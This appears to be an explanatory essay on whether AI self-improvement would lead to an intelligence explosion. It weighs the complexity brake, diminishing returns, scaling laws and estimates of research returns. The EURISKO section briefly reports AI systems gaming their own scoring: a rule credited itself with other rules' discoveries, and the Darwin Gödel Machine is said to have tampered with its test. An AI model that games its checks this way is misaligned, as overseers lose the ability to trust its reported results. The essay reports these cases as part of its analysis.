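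The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Researchers in his field learn to ask which easier question they must answer first, and human-level AI depended on many easier questions that nobody could answer. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

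Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but he thought Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away. This is a good answer to Aaronson's guess that AI would take centuries, but it counts equally against anyone who is confident that AI is close.

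Aaronson also doubted that machine minds could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Any computer above a certain threshold can simulate any other, though perhaps more slowly. If minds work the same way, an advanced AI might understand nothing that people could not in principle understand. It could still think far faster, since a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one would do a century's thinking in less than four days.

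### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week after the article with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, reprints much of the exchange.

Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his name for the exponential improvement of information technology, is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behavior of the whole gas is highly predictable. In the same way, he argued, individual projects succeed or fail unpredictably, while the price and performance of computing follow a smooth curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find another technology grew, and progress continued.

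This defends a forecast about hardware, but Allen and Greaves had argued that hardware would not be enough. The falling price of computation can't be used to predict when researchers will have a theory of cognition.

Kurzweil's argument about the genome addresses the brake more directly. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each connection leads to would take about 37 bits, so a complete list would fill more than 400 trillion bytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce this to about 50 million, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design but is too small to specify every circuit separately, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, including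 about a billion similar pattern recognizers in the cortex.

The calculation is a strong reply to the claim that evolution refined every circuit individually, but it does not show that anyone can understand the brain soon. The results of a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from the instructions, and the genome produces a working brain only through living cells and years of growth and learning. Skepticblog notes that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone. Researchers would have to study the brain itself, which Allen and Greaves expected to be difficult.

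Kurzweil also remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. He gave this point little emphasis in 2011, but it turned out to be a better answer to Allen and Greaves than his argument about the genome.

### Patents as evidence for the brake

Outside neuroscience, writers most often support the brake with patent figures. Nathan Lambert, who revived the brake in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), quotes a passage claiming that patents "per thousand" peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. The passage links the decline to *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), in which the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies get diminishing returns from added complexity.

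If the passage means patents per thousand people, it is out of date for the United States. The US patent office granted about 25,000 patents in 1890, when the population was 63 million, or 0.4 per thousand people. By 1980 the rate had dropped below 0.3, so Tainter was writing after a long decline. In 2019 the office granted about 354,000 patents, and the population was 328 million, so the rate was 1.1 per thousand. Inventors abroad received about half of those patents, but even without them the rate was about 0.5, higher than in 1890.

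Tainter later worked on a better measure of how productive innovation is, using US patent records. *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), which he wrote with Strumsky and Lobo, found that teams of inventors had grown since the 1970s while the number of patents per inventor had fallen by roughly a fifth. This fits the idea that inventions require more and more specialists. But the teams listed on patents may also have grown because inventions became bigger or because it became common to name more contributors.

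Newer data suggest the opposite. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reproduces an abstract describing a 45-year panel of the patents of all US firms. Average patents per unit of research and development input rose over the period, and patenting showed no systematic long-term decline after controlling for those inputs.

Neither result settles much about the brake. Patent counts depend on patent law and company strategy as well as on invention, and they do not measure how hard it is to understand a natural system. The economists' evidence of falling research productivity is better, but it compares research effort with gains in output, and the decline could have many causes. The brake is easier to test on the brain and on AI.

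### Copying a brain

One common reply to Allen and Greaves is that people can copy a brain without understanding it. A day after their article appeared, Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanners were improving exponentially and that a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would think, whether or not anyone knew how. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, which also requires knowing how the parts work together. Cannon saw no reason scanners could not capture activity as well as structure, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging. But that method tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it cannot show what any single neuron does.

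Since 2011 researchers have become much better at mapping the brain's wiring. They cut tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use trained neural networks to follow each fiber from slice to slice. People then correct the networks' errors.

| Wiring map | Published | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | March 2023 | 3,016 neurons |
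| Adult female fruit fly, whole brain | October 2024 | about 139,000 neurons |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | October 2025 | about 166,000 neurons |
| Human cortex, about one cubic millimeter | May 2024 | about 57,000 cells, of which 16,000 are neurons |
| Mouse visual cortex, about one cubic millimeter | April 2025 | more than 200,000 cells |

Between 1986 and 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about every four years and four months on average. If this pace continued, a map of a whole human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would arrive around 2107. The average is a poor guide because nearly all the growth came after 2020, but even a pace twice as fast would not produce one by 2045.

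Brain simulation has lagged behind brain mapping. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years but still cannot simulate all of its behavior, largely because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing one.

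In November 2025 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They approximated the wiring by combining data from many animals, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

Allen and Greaves have been mostly right about copying so far. The best evidence against them comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers simulated more than 125,000 of its neurons, using the same simple equation for every cell and taking the connections from the map. When they stimulated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and help extend the fly's mouthparts. Most of the predictions they checked agreed with experiments on real flies. For this behavior, the researchers could predict a great deal from the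 wiring without understanding each cell individually. Nobody knows how well this approach will work for larger brains, where learning changes far more of the wiring's effect.

### Building AI without a theory of the mind

The premise that AI research would run into the same brake held up much worse. In 2012, one year after the article, a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition in image recognition. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, counting an answer as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses. The engineers chose a general design and showed the network more than a million labeled pictures, and a standard procedure adjusted its 60 million coefficients to reduce the errors. They did not have to write down what a dog or a bicycle looks like.

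Developers make language models in much the same way. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure changes its coefficients slightly to make the real continuation more likely. The procedure repeats this across trillions of words. Anything the model learns about chess or mathematics helps it predict the next move in a record of a chess game or the next line of a proof. In a later stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

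Developers need to know a great deal about training models, but little about how thinking works. They found by experiment that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as they add data, parameters and computing power. They can use this regularity to plan a bigger model without being able to explain how it will solve a problem. The brake as Allen and Greaves described it slows only understanding, so it does not necessarily slow gains in performance.

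To illustrate how brittle AI was, they wrote that programs of the time could not infer that a tightrope walker would have an excellent sense of balance. Current chatbots make this inference easily. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Allen put too much weight on replicating human intelligence, and suspected that strong AI would not be far off once AI could make that inference.

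By July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 Lambert, who trains language models and is skeptical of a fast takeoff, described coding assistants as "super-human" and wrote that engineering was already being automated. Agents using a tool by Andrej Karpathy could also change how a small model was trained to reduce its error, without a person choosing each change.

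Defenders of Allen and Greaves can reasonably reply that AI research did borrow from the study of minds. Artificial neurons roughly imitate real ones, the design of image-recognition networks drew on studies of the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning owes something to research on animals. They can also reply that language models learn from human writing, so the models might count as indirect copies of human thinking. But a few borrowed principles are far from a detailed scientific account of cognition, and developers can collect text without any such account.

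The other answer is that current systems are not yet the software Allen and Greaves had in mind. People still disagree about whether any system has reached human-level intelligence, and the remaining abilities, such as continual learning from experience, might depend on an insight into cognition that more training will not supply. Their forecast for 2045 therefore cannot be judged yet. But their reason for it is now much weaker, since they did not expect AI to come this far without the science they considered necessary.

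### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert uses the term "complexity brake" for a different obstacle. He accepts that AI models already help build their successors, but doubts that this loop can run without losses. He lists a lossless loop as one of three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement. The others are that the loop is closed, with models producing better models, and that each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. He expects three kinds of friction to undermine all these assumptions, so that progress over the next few years will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

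**Automated research is too narrow.** An agent can work well toward improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures. Lambert says more than 90 percent of the challenge of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where gains easily damage the model's other skills. He also recalls that "AutoML", software meant to find better model designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

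**Each additional agent adds less.** A data center might soon run the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers, but copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. Agents also need people to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four coding agents and somewhat more from thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 or 400 good tasks every day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, where the part of a job that can't be split up limits how much extra workers can speed it up.

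AI companies decide which projects get scarce computing power, and Lambert expects people to keep making these decisions and politics to keep shaping them. Many early gains come from local optimizations that cost less than a million dollars a day, but he thinks companies are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing power for AI systems to run entire experiments on their own. He expects this friction to be permanent but does not consider it substantial.

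Allen and Greaves thought that scientists' limited understanding of the mind would delay human-level AI. Lambert thinks that AI might soon meet a common definition of human-level performance, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, but that progress would still not take off. He attributes this to complexity in engineering and organizations rather than in nature. One of Kling's readers had suggested a similar "coordination" brake, arguing that most remaining problems involve a long chain of steps and bring no benefit until every step is solved. Lambert's argument is directly about self-improvement, while the 2011 article needed extra premises to become an objection to it.

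Lambert's three frictions do not all depend on the same facts. If the shortage of good tasks comes from human supervisors, a system that can plan research would remove it. Lambert predicts that the models will reach the same limit, but he offers no measurement of when. The similarity of copies would persist even if no people were involved, though developers could reduce it by training models differently. The argument about narrow research is the strongest of the three because it identifies work that lacks a test that is easy to run, and the self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026 depended on such tests.

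Progress could also be fast despite these losses. If a new model could double the speed of research and friction wasted half of the gain, research would still go one and a half times as fast, and a series of such models could keep accelerating it. Lambert's argument works only if the losses grow from one generation to the next. He says they will because frontier systems keep getting more complex, but his essay supports this with experience and examples rather than data.

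One reader replied that new models would defeat the argument from complexity by generating their own training data in mathematics, which has a nearly unlimited supply of useful problems. The reader expected the best mathematician to be an AI in 2027, with coding and then probably physics to follow. Self-generated data could work well where a computer can check the answers, but Lambert is most doubtful where it cannot. He expects AI to speed up improvements within the current approach but doubts that it will produce the next paradigm, on the scale of the reasoning models that appeared with OpenAI's o1. If an AI system found such a paradigm largely on its own, that would be strong evidence against his view.

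## Diminishing returns to intelligence: the argument and its mathematics

Lambert expects self-improvement to lose part of each gain to friction. Even without friction, diminishing returns could slow the loop. Few people in the dispute deny that improvements get harder to find, but they disagree about whether the difficulty rises faster than the ability of the systems doing the work.

### Chalmers's premise and the obstacles to it

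In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) broke Good's short argument into premises so that critics could say which one they rejected. He called the crucial premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people build a system 10 percent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that system can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the 49th system is more than 100 times as intelligent as people. Chalmers thought that critics might do best to attack this thesis. In his example of how it could fail, a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each system is still more intelligent than the last, but their intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the human level.

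Intelligence can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. If the first generation gained 10 percent and later ones gained a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, although doubling would take more than 600 generations. People use "diminishing returns" whether or not growth levels off, so the phrase alone does not imply a ceiling.

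Chalmers also listed other obstacles to an intelligence explosion and answered most of them.

| Obstacle | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|
| Human intelligence is already near the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to a limit |
| People cannot build anything smarter than themselves | They can probably emulate brains and then improve on them |
| Returns diminish | Small differences between designers lead to large differences in what they design |
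| The ability that amplifies itself brings few other abilities with it | A good enough designer could build other systems that have them |
| A disaster or a lack of energy or money stops the process | Disasters are possible, but foreseeable energy would probably last for many generations of systems |
| People or AI systems choose not to continue | This is the most likely obstacle, though it may not arise |

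The argument needs only an ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, not a single quantity called intelligence. The fourth obstacle matters because an explosion in programming ability would change much less if scientific reasoning did not improve along with it.

To answer the worry about diminishing returns, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that their abilities differ relatively little, but that one designed a computer and the other would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison shows that ability matters a great deal at a given moment, but not that the next step will be as easy. Later computer scientists as talented as Turing have not each produced something as important as the computer, perhaps because Turing's generation had already made the discoveries that were within reach.

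In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers again called the proportionality thesis the key issue. He was mildly disappointed that the commentators had paid it so little attention.

### Naam's square law

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, put numbers on the objection in two 2014 blog posts, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam drew an analogy with computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a problem twice as large. Naam thought the work of designing minds very likely grows at least as fast.

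His second post included a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence meant the ability to do AI research. A human team of level 1 builds an AI of level 2, which takes 2² = 4 units of effort under the square law. The AI is twice as good at research as the team, so in the same time it does 8 units of work, enough to build a successor of level √8, or 2.83. The next two systems reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. An AI of level 4 would do 16 units of work per generation, exactly the amount needed to build another AI of level 4, so it couldn't build a better one.

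Naam's first post gave a more pessimistic figure. He wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself". That figure is √2 divided by 2, which follows if a level-1 team can build only a level-1 system in the time available, so that a level-2 AI can build one of level √2. But in his example the team has already built a level-2 system, so the figure makes sense only if the AI gets a quarter of the time the team had. With equal time, it builds a successor 41 percent more intelligent than itself, as in the chart. Gwern adds that an AI could always match its own level by copying itself.

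Naam concluded from the chart that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence prevents a runaway. This is true of the model, but the ceiling depends heavily on how steeply difficulty rises. If difficulty grows exponentially, the series stops at about 3.15. If it grows as intelligence to the power of 1.1, the series stops at 2,048, which most people would call an explosion.

The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same amount of time and the same number of workers. Gwern objects that an AI facing a harder problem could spend more computing power on it. In Naam's model, a level 4 AI that works four times as long can build a level 8 AI. A hundred copies that cooperated perfectly would raise the ceiling from 4 to 400.

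Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, explained how faster hardware might supply the copies. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an AI that needed 10,000 computers at first would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Hertling agreed with Naam that AI would not take off within weeks, partly because testing 1,000 possible improvements one after another could take 1.4 years. He expected a population of fast AI systems to transform the world even if no individual system became much smarter. Naam noted that his chart left out new hardware from outside. Real copies would also cooperate imperfectly, so a hundred of them would raise the ceiling by less than a hundredfold.

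### When research effort accumulates

A deeper problem with Naam's model is that each generation has to repeat all the design work. AI developers keep the code, data and methods of earlier systems and add to them. A better model therefore counts the total effort since research began.

Suppose that reaching level I takes a total effort of I^p. The exponent p measures how steeply difficulty rises, and p = 2 is Naam's square law. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research and supply effort at a rate equal to their level. Total effort then grows at the rate I:

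d(I^p)/dt = I, and therefore dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p

The result also follows without calculus. Doubling the level multiplies the total effort by 2^p and doubles the speed at which the systems supply it, so each doubling takes 2^(p−1) times as long as the one before.

| p | Naam's model, with equal time per generation | Model with accumulating effort | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
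| 3 | Levels off at 2.8 | Grows as the square root of time | 4 times as long |
| 2 | Levels off at 4 | Grows steadily in a straight line | Twice as long |
| 1.5 | Levels off at 8 | Grows as the square of time | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Doubles every generation | Grows exponentially | Equally long |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 8, 128 and so on | Reaches infinity in finite time | 0.7 times as long |

Under the square law (p = 2), the ceiling at 4 disappears once effort accumulates. If a level-1 team supplies one unit of effort a month, the loop goes from level 1 to level 10 in 18 months. If the team itself stayed at level 1, its work would reach only about level 4.4 in that time. Feedback helps a lot even under this law, but progress does not speed up.

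The returns to research effort, r, are the percentage gain in a technology from one percent more total effort. Here r equals 1/p. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1. Returns can therefore diminish in the everyday sense, with each new level requiring more effort than the last, while growth continues or even becomes exponential. Critics need to show that r is below 1, and published estimates for AI software are too uncertain to rule out values above or below 1.

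The finite-time case goes back at least to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described a version in 1985. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. If AI systems running on those computers do the research, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite within four years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this is much harder to achieve than the equation suggests. Somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next. If this always takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, as in the series 1, 2, 8, 128, but it doesn't reach infinity on any date. The paper describes it as plausible that automation would shorten the generations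 and accelerate progress until the generations could not get much shorter. Progress would then continue exponentially at the speed of machines and finally level off.

AI progress could be fast enough to be dangerous even if it eventually levels off. The paper notes that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of its progress, a decade of human-only progress would take one year. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, the physicist Theodore Modis argued that exponential trends in nature always turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. This is a good reason to expect a limit eventually, but it doesn't show how high the limit is.

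In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general formula, in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount and quality of the effort to improve the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the equation above, optimization power is I and recalcitrance is p·I^(p−1), so recalcitrance rises with intelligence when p is above 1 and falls when p is below 1. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the "crossover", after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting days or less.

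Bostrom's ratio fits all these outcomes, so people can use it to state their disagreement but not to settle it. He also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance near human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb most of what people have written. This example is much weaker now, because developers have already trained language models on a large share of that writing.

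### What "twice as intelligent" means

The value of p depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that if the proportionality thesis holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The evidence critics cite from chess also depends on the choice of scale.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the ratings of chess programs, which rose nearly linearly for more than 30 years although computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. The post suggested that designing better machines might be similar, with exponentially better designers making only linear progress. If the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than linearly.

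But Elo chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the same record looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The forum post *The Curve of Capability* defends a similar rule for work in general: every significant gain requires doubling the inputs. A programmer can write a significantly better program in two years than in one, but adding one day to a year makes no significant difference. The rule is plausible, but its effect on self-improvement depends on how much each "significant gain" adds to research ability.

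In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad directly disputes Chalmers's premise. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives part of the evidence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Instead, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs.

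This is good evidence against the view that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. It bears less directly on the proportionality thesis, which compares designers' ability with that of what they design. The logarithmic scale also accounts for part of the pattern, at least in chess and Go.

The growth equation avoids the problem by fixing the scale so that a system of level 2 does twice as much useful research per month as a system of level 1. Ordinary tests do not measure this, so an AI that doubles its score on a programming test may be much less or much more than twice as useful to a research team.

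In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter argued that a gain in speed is not the same as a gain in intelligence, because minds that speed up along with everything around them notice no change. The formal measure of intelligence that he developed with Shane Legg also has a maximum score, so intelligence can't grow to infinity on that measure. But something with a ceiling on one measure can still grow without limit on another. For example, as a machine's reliability approaches 100 percent, its average time between failures grows without limit.

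### Yudkowsky's chain reaction and the evidence from evolution

In 2008 Yudkowsky repeatedly compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, as *Why AI may not foom* recounts. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms, releasing more neutrons. Each neutron leads to an average of k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

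Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the figures for the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,150 generations, which took two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

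The example shows that a tiny change in k can determine whether a reaction dies out or runs away, and that the speed depends heavily on how long each generation takes. But k barely changes as neutrons multiply in a reactor, whereas in AI research it would fall as researchers used up the easy improvements, or rise if new discoveries made others possible. The two sides disagreed about how k would change. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy.

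He also set out the case for a k below 1, which he called a fizzle. If w units of work on self-improvement return only log(w) units, an AI that invests 1,000 units gets 6.908 back. Adding these to the original investment raises the return only to 6.915. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an artificial John von Neumann, who does less interesting work than the real one because the easy discoveries are gone. The formula may understate the returns to reinvestment because it treats an improvement as a one-time gain, whereas a better algorithm makes all later work faster.

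To argue that k was well above 1, Yudkowsky relied mainly on human evolution. He reasoned that if each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection, the later gains should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but they did not. Australopithecus appeared about 4 million years ago with a brain of around 450 cubic centimeters. Homo erectus, with around twice that, followed about 2 million years later, and modern humans, with about 1,350, appeared less than 2 million years after that. Yudkowsky added that people had invented farming, science and computers even though, unlike an AI, they could not reinvest the gains in larger or faster brains.

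This is weak evidence against a very steep rise in difficulty. The comparison uses time as a measure of effort, but selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once early humans competed through tools, language and alliances. The result also depends on the starting point. Nervous systems are perhaps 600 million years old, so brain size tripled in less than the last one percent of their history, which would give an absurd r of more than 100. Starting with Australopithecus gives a far lower value, and the fossils don't show which starting point is right.

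Evolution also differs from self-improvement because smarter apes did not design their descendants' brains. Fossils can at most show how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and an AI researcher might find the same steps much easier or harder. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that became intelligent can study its own history. People would therefore see a fairly smooth path behind them even if such paths were extremely rare. Yudkowsky discussed this bias in the report and called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified".

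### What a small advantage is worth

Gwern's essay gives another reply to Naam, which is that even if intelligence is very hard to increase, a small increase may be worth a great deal. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, and the best program of 2016 had a rating of 3358. By the Elo formula, the program would win about 94 percent of its games against him and 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Gwern makes a similar point about brains. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although each additional neuron has probably added less than the one before, only humans have gone to the Moon.

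Gwern also doubts that intelligence resembles the hard problems in Naam's analogy. Proofs that a problem is hard concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, turned out similarly. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out, rather than simulating the physics in detail. The difficulty of a calculation is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of getting a useful answer, although this shortcut depended on decades of laboratory work.

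These are good replies to the claim that diminishing returns would make advanced AI unimportant. Even at the ceiling in Naam's model, each AI would do four times as much research as the team that built the first one, and its owners could run many copies. The replies give less support to the prediction that self-improvement would accelerate, because a small advantage in skill, which can be enough to win nearly every chess match, brings a researcher's next discovery only slightly sooner.

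### EURISKO

Both sides of the 2008 debate also cited EURISKO, a program designed to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat began work on it in the late 1970s, after his earlier program AM stopped finding interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. Lenat thought AM stalled because its rules of thumb never changed. In EURISKO, rules could inspect, alter and combine other rules, and each rule had a score for its past usefulness. A good rule for finding rules could therefore improve the whole search.

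EURISKO is best known for helping Lenat design a fleet of spaceships for a 1981 national tournament of the war game Traveller. The program favored large numbers of slow, heavily armed ships over the balanced fleets that experienced players used. Lenat won, and he won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules. But he had regularly sorted through EURISKO's ideas and discarded the poor ones, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

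EURISKO then stalled too, partly because of its scoring system. Lenat found that one new rule had quickly earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. He had to prevent the rules from modifying part of the program. The Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with its test in much the same way four decades later.

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown offered a more general explanation in 1984. AM had made discoveries because its concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small random change often produced another meaningful concept, but small changes to a complicated rule of thumb mostly produced nonsense. Lenat came to believe that programs also needed far more knowledge of the world, and that year he started Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by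 hand.

Yudkowsky treated EURISKO as a case of k below 1, in which each improvement led to fewer than one further improvement on average, and thought that a more capable program could still pass that threshold. Hanson, who put more weight on what a mind knows than on its general design, took Lenat's later move to Cyc as support for his view. EURISKO's stall is consistent with both explanations, since a small program with little knowledge would stall under either. The evidence is also limited because almost everything known about EURISKO comes from Lenat's own accounts. Still, the stall counts against the idea that a system can escape diminishing returns just by changing its own rules for finding improvements.

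## Diminishing returns in AI research as measured

When Yudkowsky and Naam argued over diminishing returns, neither could say how much research it takes to improve AI. Economists had started to measure this for other technologies, and several groups have since tried to do the same for AI.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by a skilled worker's wage, so spending on equipment and materials counts as extra researchers.

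Computer chips are a famous case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. Across the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

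These figures show diminishing returns in the everyday sense, but they don't show that r is below 1. Research productivity falls whenever steady growth requires even slightly more researchers. The returns to research effort, r, are the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, 35 percent divided by 7 percent gives an r of about 5. For the whole economy, productivity grew by one or two percent a year and research effort by about four, so r is well below 1.

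Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in industries whose products added little to the research workforce. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, does not double the number of chip designers. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress on chips would have accelerated. The results therefore can't show what would happen in an industry whose product added substantially to its own research workforce.

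### What scaling laws add

AI developers can predict one kind of diminishing returns quite well. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power.

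A small drop in prediction error can make a model much more useful, so researchers also measure capability more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into one scale. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Epoch's data imply that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. This relationship has roughly held over many orders of magnitude. Each further point therefore requires about the same percentage increase in training compute, which is a larger absolute amount each time.

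Scaling laws describe the result of putting more computing power into a given method, but not how hard it is to find a better one. In 2022, for example, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as the company's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla did better because the team made it smaller and trained it on more text.

Researchers measure such gains as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Estimates of r for AI compare the growth of this efficiency with the growth of research effort.

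### Estimating r for AI software

If research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They took efficiency growth from earlier studies and measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

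The estimates are highly uncertain. The 90 percent interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

These intervals do not cover every source of error. Language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which came from computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress and assumed it was constant. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some gains counted as research progress may have depended on larger computers, which would make r too high. But r would be too low because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

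The same article gives the figures for a second estimate, based on OpenAI's research inputs. From 2022 to 2025 the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research costs, as Ho and Whitfill guess, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96.

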